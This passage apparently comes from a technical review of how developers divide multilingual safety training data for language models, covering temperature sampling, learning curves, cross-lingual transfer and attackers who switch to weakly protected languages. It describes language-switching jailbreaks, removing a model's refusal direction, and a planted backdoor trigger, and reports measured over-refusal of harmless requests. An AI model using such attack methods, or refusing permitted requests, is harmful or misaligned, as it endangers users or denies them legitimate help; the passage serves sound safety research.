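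Weighting the loss has a similar effect to repeating examples. Importance weighting multiplies each group's loss by its share of the population divided by its share of the training set. Like design weights in a survey, this makes the average reflect real use but adds noise when a few weights are very large. Rolf and colleagues prove that when weights mainly make up for a poor allocation, a better allocation with different weights gives the same average loss with less noise.

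In their experiments, importance weighting had little effect on the student and census data and increased the error on the book reviews. On the two image datasets, group distributionally robust optimisation, also known as group-robust training, reduced the worse-off group's error more than importance weighting did, and sometimes reduced the average error too. This method minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Both methods helped most when a group had very few training examples, and much less once the allocation was good. They are useful when a developer can't collect more data, but they can't replace collecting it.

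### Temperature sampling

Developers of multilingual models have faced the same problem with pretraining text. For a model covering Southeast Asian languages, *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) calculated that sampling in proportion to the available text would give English 94.3 per cent of the data. The usual remedy is temperature sampling, which *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) defines as follows, where s_l is a language's share of the available text:

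sampling share of language l = s_l^(1/T) / Σ s_k^(1/T)

At T = 1, each language's share of the sample matches its share of the available text. As T rises, the shares become more equal. Google's multilingual BERT used an exponent 1/T of 0.7 in 2018. In 2019, Arivazhagan and colleagues used temperature sampling for machine translation between many languages, and Facebook's XLM-R used an exponent of 0.3.

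Temperature sampling has the same form as power allocation in surveys, with q = 1/T. If strata have equal learning curves, it also matches the training rule when T = 1 + p, so p = ½ would give a temperature of 1.5. However, temperature sampling starts from s_l, which measures available text, rather than W_h, which measures use. Bengali's share of speakers is far larger than its share of online text, so a developer who divides safety examples by text share would give it too few. The developer should instead start from W_h and adjust for a_h where evidence exists.

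The Gamayun team measured the trade-off using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Raising T from 1.43 to 3.33 lowered perplexity from 3.55 to 3.22 in the low-resource language they report, but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one high-resource language.

In the invented example, applying these two temperatures to the population shares gives nearly the same average failure rate, 1.97 and 1.98 per cent. But the rare context's failure rate is 11.7 per cent at the lower temperature and 6.0 per cent at the higher one. A developer who tuned T only to minimise the average could easily choose either temperature.

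Some newer methods avoid choosing a temperature. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026), a speech recognition system for Singapore's four main languages, repeats examples until each language has the same number. Its developers considered temperature sampling too sensitive to the choice of T, and accepted somewhat longer training to make the datasets equal. This is practical with four languages, but with hundreds, the smallest datasets would have to be repeated many times.

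### Adjusting the mixture during training

A developer can also change the mixture during training as results arrive. *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains* (2026) tested two ways of doing this with language models. One uses a bandit algorithm, which favours languages where more training seems promising or its benefit is still uncertain. The other uses gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model. For a given model, both methods oversampled roughly the same five languages. For Gemma 2 9B, four of the five were low-resource, while for XLM-R they included languages with moderate resources, such as Hebrew. The best languages to oversample may therefore depend on the model, as failure rates do.

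The theory of multi-distribution learning shows how much such adjustment can save. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, describe the problem as learning one predictor for k groups, so that its error in the worst group is within ε of the lowest achievable. The complexity of the predictor, written d, is its VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns it can fit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is

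- dk/ε² for the best known methods that fix the allocation in advance
- (d + k)/ε² for methods that choose each sample in the light of earlier results.

With d = 10,000 and k = 60, the first figure is about 60 times the second. Learning each group separately requires enough samples to handle the predictor's complexity in every one of the 60 groups, while adaptive sampling requires them only once. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao proved the adaptive result in 2022 for a finite set of candidate predictors, with the logarithm of the number of candidates in place of d. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to infinite sets.

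Most of these methods work like a game between two players. One chooses a predictor that does well on the current mixture of groups, and the other shifts the mixture towards groups where that predictor does badly. The learner then draws more examples from those groups.

A developer can't retrain a language model after every example, but a few rounds of retraining can bring most of the benefit. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao show why with a constructed case in which examples from one group don't help with another. With 100 languages, and ignoring constants, 89 languages need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000 each, and one needs 10,000. Because the learner doesn't know which is which, a fixed plan would have to give every language 10,000 examples, a million in total. In three rounds, the learner can give every language 100 examples, then give 1,000 to each of the 11 it still fails on, then give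 10,000 to the last one, for a total of 31,000. Two rounds would take about 110,000.

These results are more useful for choosing a strategy than for deciding how much data to collect. The VC dimension of a large language model is so high that the formulas give no useful number of examples. The final predictor may also be a vote among several models or a random choice between them, whereas a developer usually deploys one model. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues prove that requiring a single fixed predictor from the original set can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

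Always collecting more data for the worst stratum can also waste the budget. If most of that stratum's failure rate is a floor that more data can't lower, it will stay the worst and keep taking the budget. The developer should stop adding examples there when they no longer help.

### Whether safety training follows such curves

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) observes that alignment has no scaling law comparable to those relating a model's pretraining loss to its size and data. The evidence on safety fine-tuning consists mostly of short curves for single models.

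Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) report one of the more detailed curves in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 600 to 1,800 safety examples and tested it on 2,000 other harmful prompts from the same dataset. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75 per cent with 600 examples to 1.00 with 1,000 and 0.70 with 1,800. Under the square-root curve in the worked example, it would have fallen only to 1.6 per cent with 1,800 examples. The measured rate fell much faster than that curve up to 1,000 examples and roughly in line with it afterwards. However, the difference between 1.00 and 0.70 per cent is six prompts out of 2,000, too few to tell whether the rate had reached a floor or was still falling slowly.

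At larger sizes the curve is much flatter. Li and colleagues also compared random samples of 2,400 examples with the full datasets they came from. Training on all of TRIDENT-Edge, about eight times as much data, reduced the average unsafe rate over six sets of test prompts only from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent. Training on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak reduced it from 17.7 to 10.8 per cent. These changes correspond to exponents of about 0.07 and 0.11, far below the ½ in the worked example.

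Other experiments also found large early gains. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones and found that a few hundred were enough for a substantial improvement. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that about 1,000 examples worked well for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), the performance of safety classifiers levelled off at 5,000 examples.

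If curves in other languages have the same shape, the first several hundred examples in a language help far more than another several thousand in English. A single exponent for all strata would not account for this, because English may be on the flat part of its curve while Hausa is still on the steep part. But none of these experiments compared languages, so a developer would have to check whether the curves have the same shape.

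The number of examples is also an unreliable measure of how much useful training data a stratum has. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 700 carefully chosen examples made reasoning models about as safe as training on the full dataset of 40,000. Matching that result took 5,616 examples when a judge model selected them and 21,566 when simple rules did. Better selection lowers a_h, and in a language where every example needs a translator, it may be a better use of money than a larger dataset.

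Training examples also need to match the failure. Canale planted a backdoor in models of several sizes that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared. Such a trigger is an extreme kind of rare context. Training on 128 to 256 examples that contained the trigger removed the behaviour, but general safety training without the trigger failed to remove it in four of the five sizes. General training may work better for natural rare contexts, but a developer can't assume that it will.

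### Two failure rates with one budget

Adding refusals to training data can lower the unsafe rate but raise over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. In the experiments on reasoning models, training without harmless examples produced attack success rates of 1.3 to 2.0 per cent but over-refusal rates as high as 54.7 per cent. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but attack success rose to between 4.0 and 7.3 per cent.

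Li and colleagues got a better tradeoff between unsafe responses and over-refusals by using more harmless examples. With 1,200 safety examples alone, the unsafe rate was 0.85 per cent and the over-refusal rate was 12.0 per cent. Adding 1,200 harmless requests that looked dangerous raised the unsafe rate to 1.10 per cent but cut the over-refusal rate to 1.4 per cent. A stratum's budget therefore has to cover both safety examples and harmless requests that look dangerous.

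### Failures that more examples don't remove

A floor changes the best allocation even though F_h doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the rare context's failure rate of 20 per cent after 100 examples consists of an 18-point floor and 2 points that more data can reduce. With the same square-root curve, a_h is then 0.2 instead of 2, and the best number of examples falls from 475 to 106. Giving the context 475 examples would lower its failure rate only to 18.9 per cent.

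A developer who has measured the failure rate only once cannot tell the two cases apart. Training again with 400 examples would distinguish them, because the rate would fall to 10 per cent in the first case and 19 per cent in the second. A high failure rate shows that a stratum needs attention, but the developer needs at least two points on the learning curve to know whether more examples are the right remedy.

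More labels can't always make up for a smaller model, because a model's size can set a floor on error. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on 32 to a million labelled examples. On a test of telling true statements from false ones, the probes' error levelled off near 0.18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and near 0.056 for the largest, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its floor, and the largest needed 240. These results are for monitors rather than fine-tuned models.

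For low-resource languages, the important question is whether weak pretraining creates such a floor. Shen, Tan and colleagues (*The Language Barrier*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on the same safety data translated into ten languages. The average harmful rate fell from 77.4 to 57.4 per cent in high-resource languages but only from 80.4 to 70.6 per cent in low-resource ones. Training on one low-resource language at a time helped little, even in that language. Shen and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of low-resource text in pretraining. Poor translation may also have contributed, since a fairly small translation model produced the training data for languages such as Kamba and Igbo.

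More recent evidence suggests that much of the gap is easier to close. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Yet a pattern in the models' activations, identified using only high-resource languages, separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones. Harmful requests scored lower on this pattern than they did in high-resource languages, often too low to trigger a refusal.

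Strengthening this signal inside the model restored many refusals. One or two harmful and harmless examples in a language were often enough to improve the threshold for recognising harmful requests. This suggests that the models had already learned much of what they needed to recognise harm, and that some of the resistance to safety training in the earlier study wasn't a true floor. But Aziz and colleagues adjusted activations instead of fine-tuning, so their results don't show how many training examples would have the same effect. The models still didn't refuse some harmful requests after the adjustment, and a developer may need a better base model or a separate filter for those.

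## When safety data in one language protects another

In the learning curves so far, a developer could lower a stratum's failure rate only by adding examples from that stratum or by enlarging the whole training set. Real training examples help some strata more than others. Training on refusals in Spanish may improve safety a great deal in Portuguese but hardly at all in Zulu, so the value of a language's examples also depends on how much they help other languages.

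### Adding transfer to the learning curve

Cross-lingual transfer means that training data in one language changes how a model behaves in another. A simple way to include it is to give each pair of languages a weight. Let t_kl be the number of examples in language l that one example in language k is worth to users of language l, so that t_ll = 1. The effective number of examples in language l is then

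m_l = Σ_k t_kl n_k

and the failure rate is

e_l = a_l / m_l^p + F_l

with a_l, p and the floor F_l as before. One more example in language k lowers the average failure rate by about

V_k = p Σ_l W_l a_l t_kl / m_l^(p+1)

The sum is the example's total benefit across all languages. At the best division of the budget, V_k is the same for every language that gets examples and no higher for any language that gets none. It can therefore be best to give a large part of the budget to a language with a small population share if its examples help many other languages.

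Suppose English makes up 90 per cent of use and Swahili 10 per cent, and the developer can afford 1,000 examples. As in the earlier worked example, p is ½, a is 1 for English and 2 for Swahili, and there is no floor. Let s be the worth of an English example in Swahili, and r the worth of a Swahili example in English. Setting V equal for the two languages gives

m_S / m_E = [ (1 − s) W_S a_S / ( (1 − r) W_E a_E ) ]^(2/3)

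| s | r | English examples | Swahili examples | English failure rate | Swahili failure rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 732 | 268 | 3.7% | 12.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 805 | 195 | 3.5% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 3.2% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 182 | 818 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

If Swahili examples do nothing for English users, the best number of Swahili examples falls to zero once an English example protects Swahili users about 0.29 times as well as a Swahili example does. Swahili users still have a much higher failure rate than English users at that point, but adding English examples lowers the average failure rate more than adding Swahili ones. In the last row, Swahili examples protect English users nearly as well as English examples do, while English examples do little for Swahili users. Swahili then gets 82 per cent of the data despite accounting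 for 10 per cent of use, and English users have a slightly lower failure rate than in the first row.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, give a mathematical reason to expect such weights. For a small training step, they show that the fall in another language's loss depends on how well the two languages' gradients agree. If g_k and g_l are the gradients for languages k and l, this suggests

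t_kl ≈ (g_k · g_l) / (g_l · g_l)

The weight is zero if the two gradients are unrelated and negative if they conflict. It also changes during training, so a constant t_kl is an approximation.

Training in one language can make a model less safe in another. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of six small models on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs, with each copy trained in one of nine languages. Llama-3.2-3B then complied with more harmful English requests, whichever language it was trained in. Gemma-3-4B generally complied with fewer harmful English requests after training in another language, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. The training data weren't safety examples, so the results don't give values for t_kl, but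 they show that an English test can miss damage in another language, or even show an improvement when safety in that language has worsened.

### Four mixes of European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues used RefusEU to study transfer in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They started from versions whose refusals other developers had already removed, which made it easier to attribute later refusals to the new training. Developers remove refusals by finding the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions, known as the refusal direction, and deleting that component from the model's computations.

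The team then trained both models on four mixes of languages. The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, for RefusEU's six high-resource and six lower-resource languages. The last row is for Llama's original safety-trained versions.

| Training mix | Examples | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
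| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve (balanced) | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Original Llama | – | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

For the 70B model, the balanced mix was clearly best. With English data alone, the attack success rate was still 19.8 per cent in Slovenian and 13.5 per cent in Slovak, and the balanced mix lowered these to 1.5 and 0.7 per cent. For the 8B model, English alone protected the lower-resource languages better than the balanced mix did. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix gave the lowest rates for both models, but in their table, the 8B model's rate over all twelve languages was 3.5 per cent with the balanced mix, the highest of the four, and 2.1 per cent with the mix that left out English.

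The balanced mix also has 12 times as many examples as the English mix, so the 70B model's improvement could come from more languages, more data or both. Adding the 2,889 English examples to the other eleven languages is a more even comparison because it enlarges the training set by only 9 per cent. In the lower-resource languages, this addition cut the 70B model's rate from 2.9 to 0.8 per cent but raised the 8B model's from 2.9 to 6.0 per cent. Each mix apparently had only one training run, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

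The language of the answers may explain part of the contrast between the models. After English-only training, the 8B model's share of answers in the user's language fell by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the question. If the 8B model switched to English for harmful requests, its English refusals would have protected it in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that forcing smaller models to answer in the user's language could make them less safe, which fits this explanation. But a person who writes in Slovak may not be able to read an English refusal.

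### Training on one language at a time

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of examples for each. This is the fairest test of transfer in their study. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for six of the twelve training languages.

| Training language | Tested in the same language | Tested in English | Tested in Latvian | Average of all twelve |
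|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| German | 1.2 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 10.5 | 18.8 | 8.3 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 26.6 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 35.0 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

Training on English examples made the model safer in Latvian than training on Latvian examples did. English training also worked better than training in the language itself for seven of the other eleven languages. If the gains follow a square-root curve, the Latvian results imply that one English example is worth about 1.7 Latvian examples to Latvian users. A Latvian example would be worth less than a thousandth of an English one to English users. For this model, a developer buying 2,889 examples should have bought them all in English.

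These weights are rough because they come from single runs and an assumed curve. The English result may again depend on answers in the wrong language. Data quality also differed between languages. In an audit of 100 training items per language, 93 of the "rejected" English answers were actually dangerous, compared with only 57 of the German ones, so the German pairs taught a weaker contrast.

Safety training in one language often protected related languages, but not reliably. Training on Spanish examples brought the rate in Portuguese down to 1.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent after training on Portuguese examples. But English, French and Latvian examples all protected Latvian better than examples in Lithuanian, its closest relative in the dataset.

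### Sixteen languages left out of training

A developer who can't afford safety data in every language needs to know how models behave in the languages left out. Neuwinger and colleagues tested this by training models on the 44 languages in MSafeTemp's training set and testing them in 60. The full training set has about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers and 1.85 million general examples. A second stage trained each model to prefer the better of its own answers.

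The table compares three models before and after both stages. The attack success rates are for translated prompts in languages other than English, and the maths score is the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, held-out languages | Over-refusal | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 10.3 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 51.4 |
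| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 68.5 |

Llama improved as much in languages absent from its safety training as in those included. Attack success also fell sharply for Apertus and Llama when two judge models from another family scored the responses, so the result doesn't depend on one judge.

Hausa and Zulu are exceptions to the averages for held-out languages. For Apertus, attack success fell only from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent in Hausa and from 12.4 to 9.7 per cent in Zulu. In the other 14 held-out languages it averaged 1.4 per cent after training, close to the 1.1 per cent in the trained languages. Hausa and Zulu were also the only held-out languages from sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the others are European, and several are closely related to a trained language, as Bosnian is to Croatian and Urdu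 is to Hindi. Basque and Georgian improved greatly without a close relative in the training set, so relatedness can't be the whole explanation. Still, an average over these 16 languages is weak evidence about the hundreds of African and Asian languages outside the test.

Safety training data in a language doesn't guarantee protection in that language either. The training set included Amharic, but the success rate of attacks in Amharic fell from 31.8 to 1.3 per cent for Apertus and rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent for Olmo. After training, Olmo refused none of the harmless requests in Amharic, so it may hardly have learned to refuse in that language. Or its Amharic may have been too poor before training for it to give harmful answers, as GPT-4's Hmong often was. Nobody has tested either explanation.

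### What the protection costs

Olmo's over-refusal rate stayed at about 10 per cent in English but rose from 0.3 to 45.1 per cent in Swahili, so an English-only test would have missed the increase. For all three models, the first stage of training raised average over-refusal and the second lowered it, though Olmo's average remained far above its starting level. Many of the responses counted as refusals after the first stage were partial or hedged answers. The human review also showed that the "harmless" labels are unreliable, but the same labels were used before and after training.

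The fall in maths scores is harder to attribute to safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general examples, which made up most of the training mix, caused it, and their other experiments support this. They trained five base models, which had only been through pretraining, on the safety data without the general examples. Maths scores fell by 5.2 points for Apertus-8B, changed by less than a point for two models and rose by 4 to 5 points for the other two. A developer may therefore be able to avoid much of the loss by choosing better general data.

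RefusEU training had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, none of the four mixes changed either model's average score by more than about 0.3 points. But the 8B model's writing quality fell more in lower-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For the lower-resource languages, translating the request into English and the answer back gave better results than having the model answer directly.

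Low attack success can also be misleading when a training set contains only refusals. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on RefusEU and found an attack success rate of zero in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which RefusEU includes. This could be excellent transfer, or the model may have learned to refuse almost everything, since RefusEU has no harmless requests with helpful answers.

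### The refusal signal inside the model

Evidence from inside the models seems to contradict these results. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied existing models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful questions and write localised versions of them. They then compared the refusal direction in English, r_en, with the corresponding difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language, r_l:

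retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_l) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100 per cent means that harmful prompts in the other language move the model's activations as far along the English refusal direction as English ones do. Zero means no movement, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, in English or the user's language. The table gives both measures in per cent for the translated prompts, with the average over the models in the last column.

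| Language | Retained signal, Mistral | Retained signal, Llama | Retained signal, Qwen 2.5 | Probability of a standard refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 0.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 | 0.2 |

Every value except Llama's for Swahili is below 10 per cent. Localised prompts gave similar results. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training gives these languages very little protection. In some cases the model clearly understood the request, as when Mistral answered a harmful question in fluent Swahili.

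Retained signal doesn't measure how safely a model behaves, though. In this study, Hausa has almost no retained signal but the highest probability of refusal, while Twi has a small positive signal in all three models but a very low probability of refusal. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, before their training, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time in Hausa, 15.3 per cent in Amharic and 16.8 per cent in Swahili. The model was therefore least safe in Swahili, the language with by far the strongest retained signal in Llama. The prompts were different, and some safe answers may have been merely incoherent, but a developer who chose languages by retained signal alone could easily choose badly.

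A model could refuse in Hausa through a different pattern of activations than in English, and the retained signal would not capture it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto restored many refusals by strengthening a weak signal, so a weak signal can still be useful. The refusal probability does not include refusals in unexpected words or in a third language. Oppong and colleagues chose this measure because they considered judge models too unreliable in these languages to measure attack success. They also caution that their evidence is correlational, and that the models break Amharic into so many small pieces that the activations may be distorted.

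The two sets of results also come from different kinds of training. Oppong and colleagues examined models whose safety training was mostly in English. Neuwinger and colleagues added refusals in 44 languages and measured the effect in 16 others. English data could transfer poorly to African languages while a broad mixture transfers well, although the results for Hausa and Zulu suggest that even a broad mixture has limits.

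### English data alone and mixed data

Two related studies looked for the parts of a model involved in refusing across several languages. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched the attention layers for neurons that strongly affected the model's response to harmful prompts but not to ordinary ones. They called a neuron shared if it met this test in both English and another language. Miao and colleagues extended the idea to pathways, which are pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers that activate together on harmful prompts or influence each other.

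Both teams then disabled the shared parts. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the shared neurons raised the attack success rate outside English from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent on translated instructions from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Disabling the same number of random neurons gave 18.4 per cent. In the pathway test, the rate rose from 32.5 to 91.7 per cent, while disabling random pathways made no real difference. These results are stronger evidence than similar activations because they show how changing the model affects its behaviour.

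Next, they trained only the neurons or pathways involved in English refusals, which make up less than 1 per cent of the parameters. They compared training on data in high-resource languages alone with training on the same data plus translations into other languages. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Method and model | AdvBench: before | AdvBench: high-resource only | AdvBench: mixed | MultiJail: before | MultiJail: high-resource only | MultiJail: mixed |
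|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 | 42.9 | 0.3 | 10.9 | 23.5 | 1.6 |
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 8.8 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Pathways, Gemma 2 9B | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

Mixed data gave the lowest rate in all ten comparisons. High-resource data alone made the model less safe in four of them, especially for Gemma. The two starting rates in the last row may be swapped, since Qwen3 has a higher rate on MultiJail everywhere else in the table, but switching them back would still leave a slight increase there. As with RefusEU, the mixed sets are also larger because they add translations to the original examples.

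Leaving one language out of the mixture better shows how much its own data adds. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, Llama's attack success rate in Bengali fell from around 70 per cent to 12.8 on AdvBench and 15.2 on MultiJail. With Bengali included, it fell to 0.6 and 6.0. Data in the other languages therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but adding Bengali examples prevented more than half of the attacks that still succeeded.

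Training so few parameters also seemed to protect general ability. Qwen3's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 85.0 to 84.1 when Zhang and colleagues trained only the selected neurons, and to 79.7 when they trained the whole model. Gemma's score fell from 79.0 to 12.9 with full training, but random guessing on a four-option test would get about 25, so something probably went wrong in that run. Miao and colleagues checked for over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that look dangerous. The rate fell for Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent for Qwen3. Because XSTest is in English, it can't rule out an increase in another language, like the one Olmo showed in Swahili.

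### Using the model's own English answers

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety training method that needs translated prompts but no written responses. The same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a harmful request in both English and, say, Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali, while the student gets only the Bengali request. Training pushes the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's, with more weight on words where the teacher is confident and the student's probabilities differ.

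Qin and colleagues trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in those languages and six others. They report that their method was safer overall than existing ones, generalised to the unseen languages and preserved general ability. Transfer was uneven with the existing methods. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the four languages lowered the attack success rate on MultiJail from 13.3 to 5.7 per cent in Korean, but raised it from 19.7 to 35.9 per cent in Javanese. In Swahili, the rate was about 95 per cent before training and stayed there under all seven standard methods they compared.

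In the allocation rule, self-distillation lowers c_h, the cost of an example, which favours covering more languages. But it can't teach the model about a danger that the model doesn't recognise in English. For instance, a model that recommends a toxic local product in Hausa may have no safer English answer to copy.

### How many languages need their own examples

Even weak transfer matters when there are many languages. In the earlier example, dividing the low-resource stratum into 60 equally used languages left each with about 84 examples and a failure rate of 22 per cent. If an example in one of these languages is worth a tenth of an example in each of the others, each language effectively has 580 examples, and the failure rate falls to 8.3 per cent. If the developer instead put all 5,040 examples into ten of the languages, the failure rate would be 6.5 per cent in those ten and 8.9 per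 cent in the other fifty, an average of 8.5. This is almost as good and requires translators for only ten languages instead of 60.

If the weight is a hundredth instead of a tenth, concentrating the data is a mistake. Splitting it evenly gives a failure rate of 17 per cent in every language, while concentrating it in ten languages gives 8.5 per cent in those ten and 28 per cent in the rest.

Assuming too much transfer can also be worse than assuming too little. In the two-language case, suppose a developer believes that an English example is worth half a Swahili one and buys only English examples. If the true value is 0.05, Swahili users get a failure rate of 28 per cent, and the average failure rate is 1.2 points above the lowest possible. Ignoring transfer when the true value is 0.5 puts the average only 0.4 points above the lowest possible. A developer who doesn't know the transfer weights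 should therefore buy some examples in the smaller language.

Measuring every weight among 60 languages would take about 60 training runs, one for each language. A more practical approach is to train on a varied set of languages, test all 60, and buy more examples for those where the failure rate stays high. For Apertus, this would have meant buying examples for only two of the 16 held-out languages, Hausa and Zulu. Those examples would probably help, because attack success fell from 26.7 to 1.2 per cent in Yoruba and from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent in Swahili, both of which were in the training set.

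Transfer therefore weakens the case for a large training set in every language, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing every language on both harmless and harmful requests.

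## When attackers choose the language

Transfer changes how many examples each language needs, but the rules for minimising average failure still weight each language by its population share. That is the right weight for people who write in their own language. If Yoruba makes up 0.05 per cent of use, ordinary Yoruba users can account for only a small part of all the conversations that go wrong. People who want dangerous instructions can pick another language if their own doesn't work. The argument against weighting deliberate misuse by frequency runs as follows:

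1. An attacker can switch languages at little cost.
2. An unsafe answer is still useful after translation into a language the attacker reads.
3. A model's failure rate differs between languages.
4. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends on the model's weakest language, not on its average over all use.

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, applied this reasoning to tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, suggests tiers of language coverage based partly on the number of speakers, but a broader threshold for adversarial testing, because attacks "can exploit any language even where ordinary usage is limited". The brief gives no figures for how often attackers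 switch languages.

A broad first test doesn't have to be large. If attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time in some language, 14 harmful prompts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, so a first pass over 200 languages takes 2,800 prompts. If the success rate is 5 per cent, the same chance takes 59 prompts per language, or 11,800 in all. Training on several hundred examples in each of 200 languages would be much more work, so the argument supports wide testing more easily than wide training.

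### How well the premises hold

Free translation software makes it easy for attackers to switch languages. In the 2023 tests of GPT-4, an attacker who could try four low-resource languages succeeded more than twice as often, on average, as one limited to a single language. Attackers in other fields also change methods when a defence improves. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that when British banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases without the card present rose sharply. The banks' losses on purchases without the card present were much higher than they had forecast.

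Not every attacker will look for the weakest language, though. Some will give up after one refusal, and others won't think of switching. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018) explain in their survey *Stackelberg Security Games* that researchers who model attacks on airports and wildlife reserves often assume that attackers favour the best target but don't always choose it. The four-step argument applies best to skilled and persistent attackers, who may be few but are probably the most dangerous.

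The second premise is weaker for languages that the model writes badly. Two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong were unclear, and a small error in technical instructions can make them useless. The benefit to an attacker depends on the failure rate multiplied by the usefulness of the answers. If answers in one language are half as useful as in English, a 6 per cent failure rate there benefits an attacker about as much as a 3 per cent rate in English. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends measuring uplift, which is how much the model adds to what the user could have done without it, as well as whether the model complied. The protection from poor answers is temporary, because answers become more useful as the model gets better at the language.

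The third premise holds for only some models. Apertus-v1.5 complied far more often in Yoruba than in German, which gives an attacker a clear reason to switch languages. Most of the newer models in the MultiJail comparison had almost no average gap between high-resource and low-resource languages, and some models are least safe in English. For those models, the least safe language may also be the one with the most users, in which case weighting by frequency already directs data to it.

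### Filters and other routes

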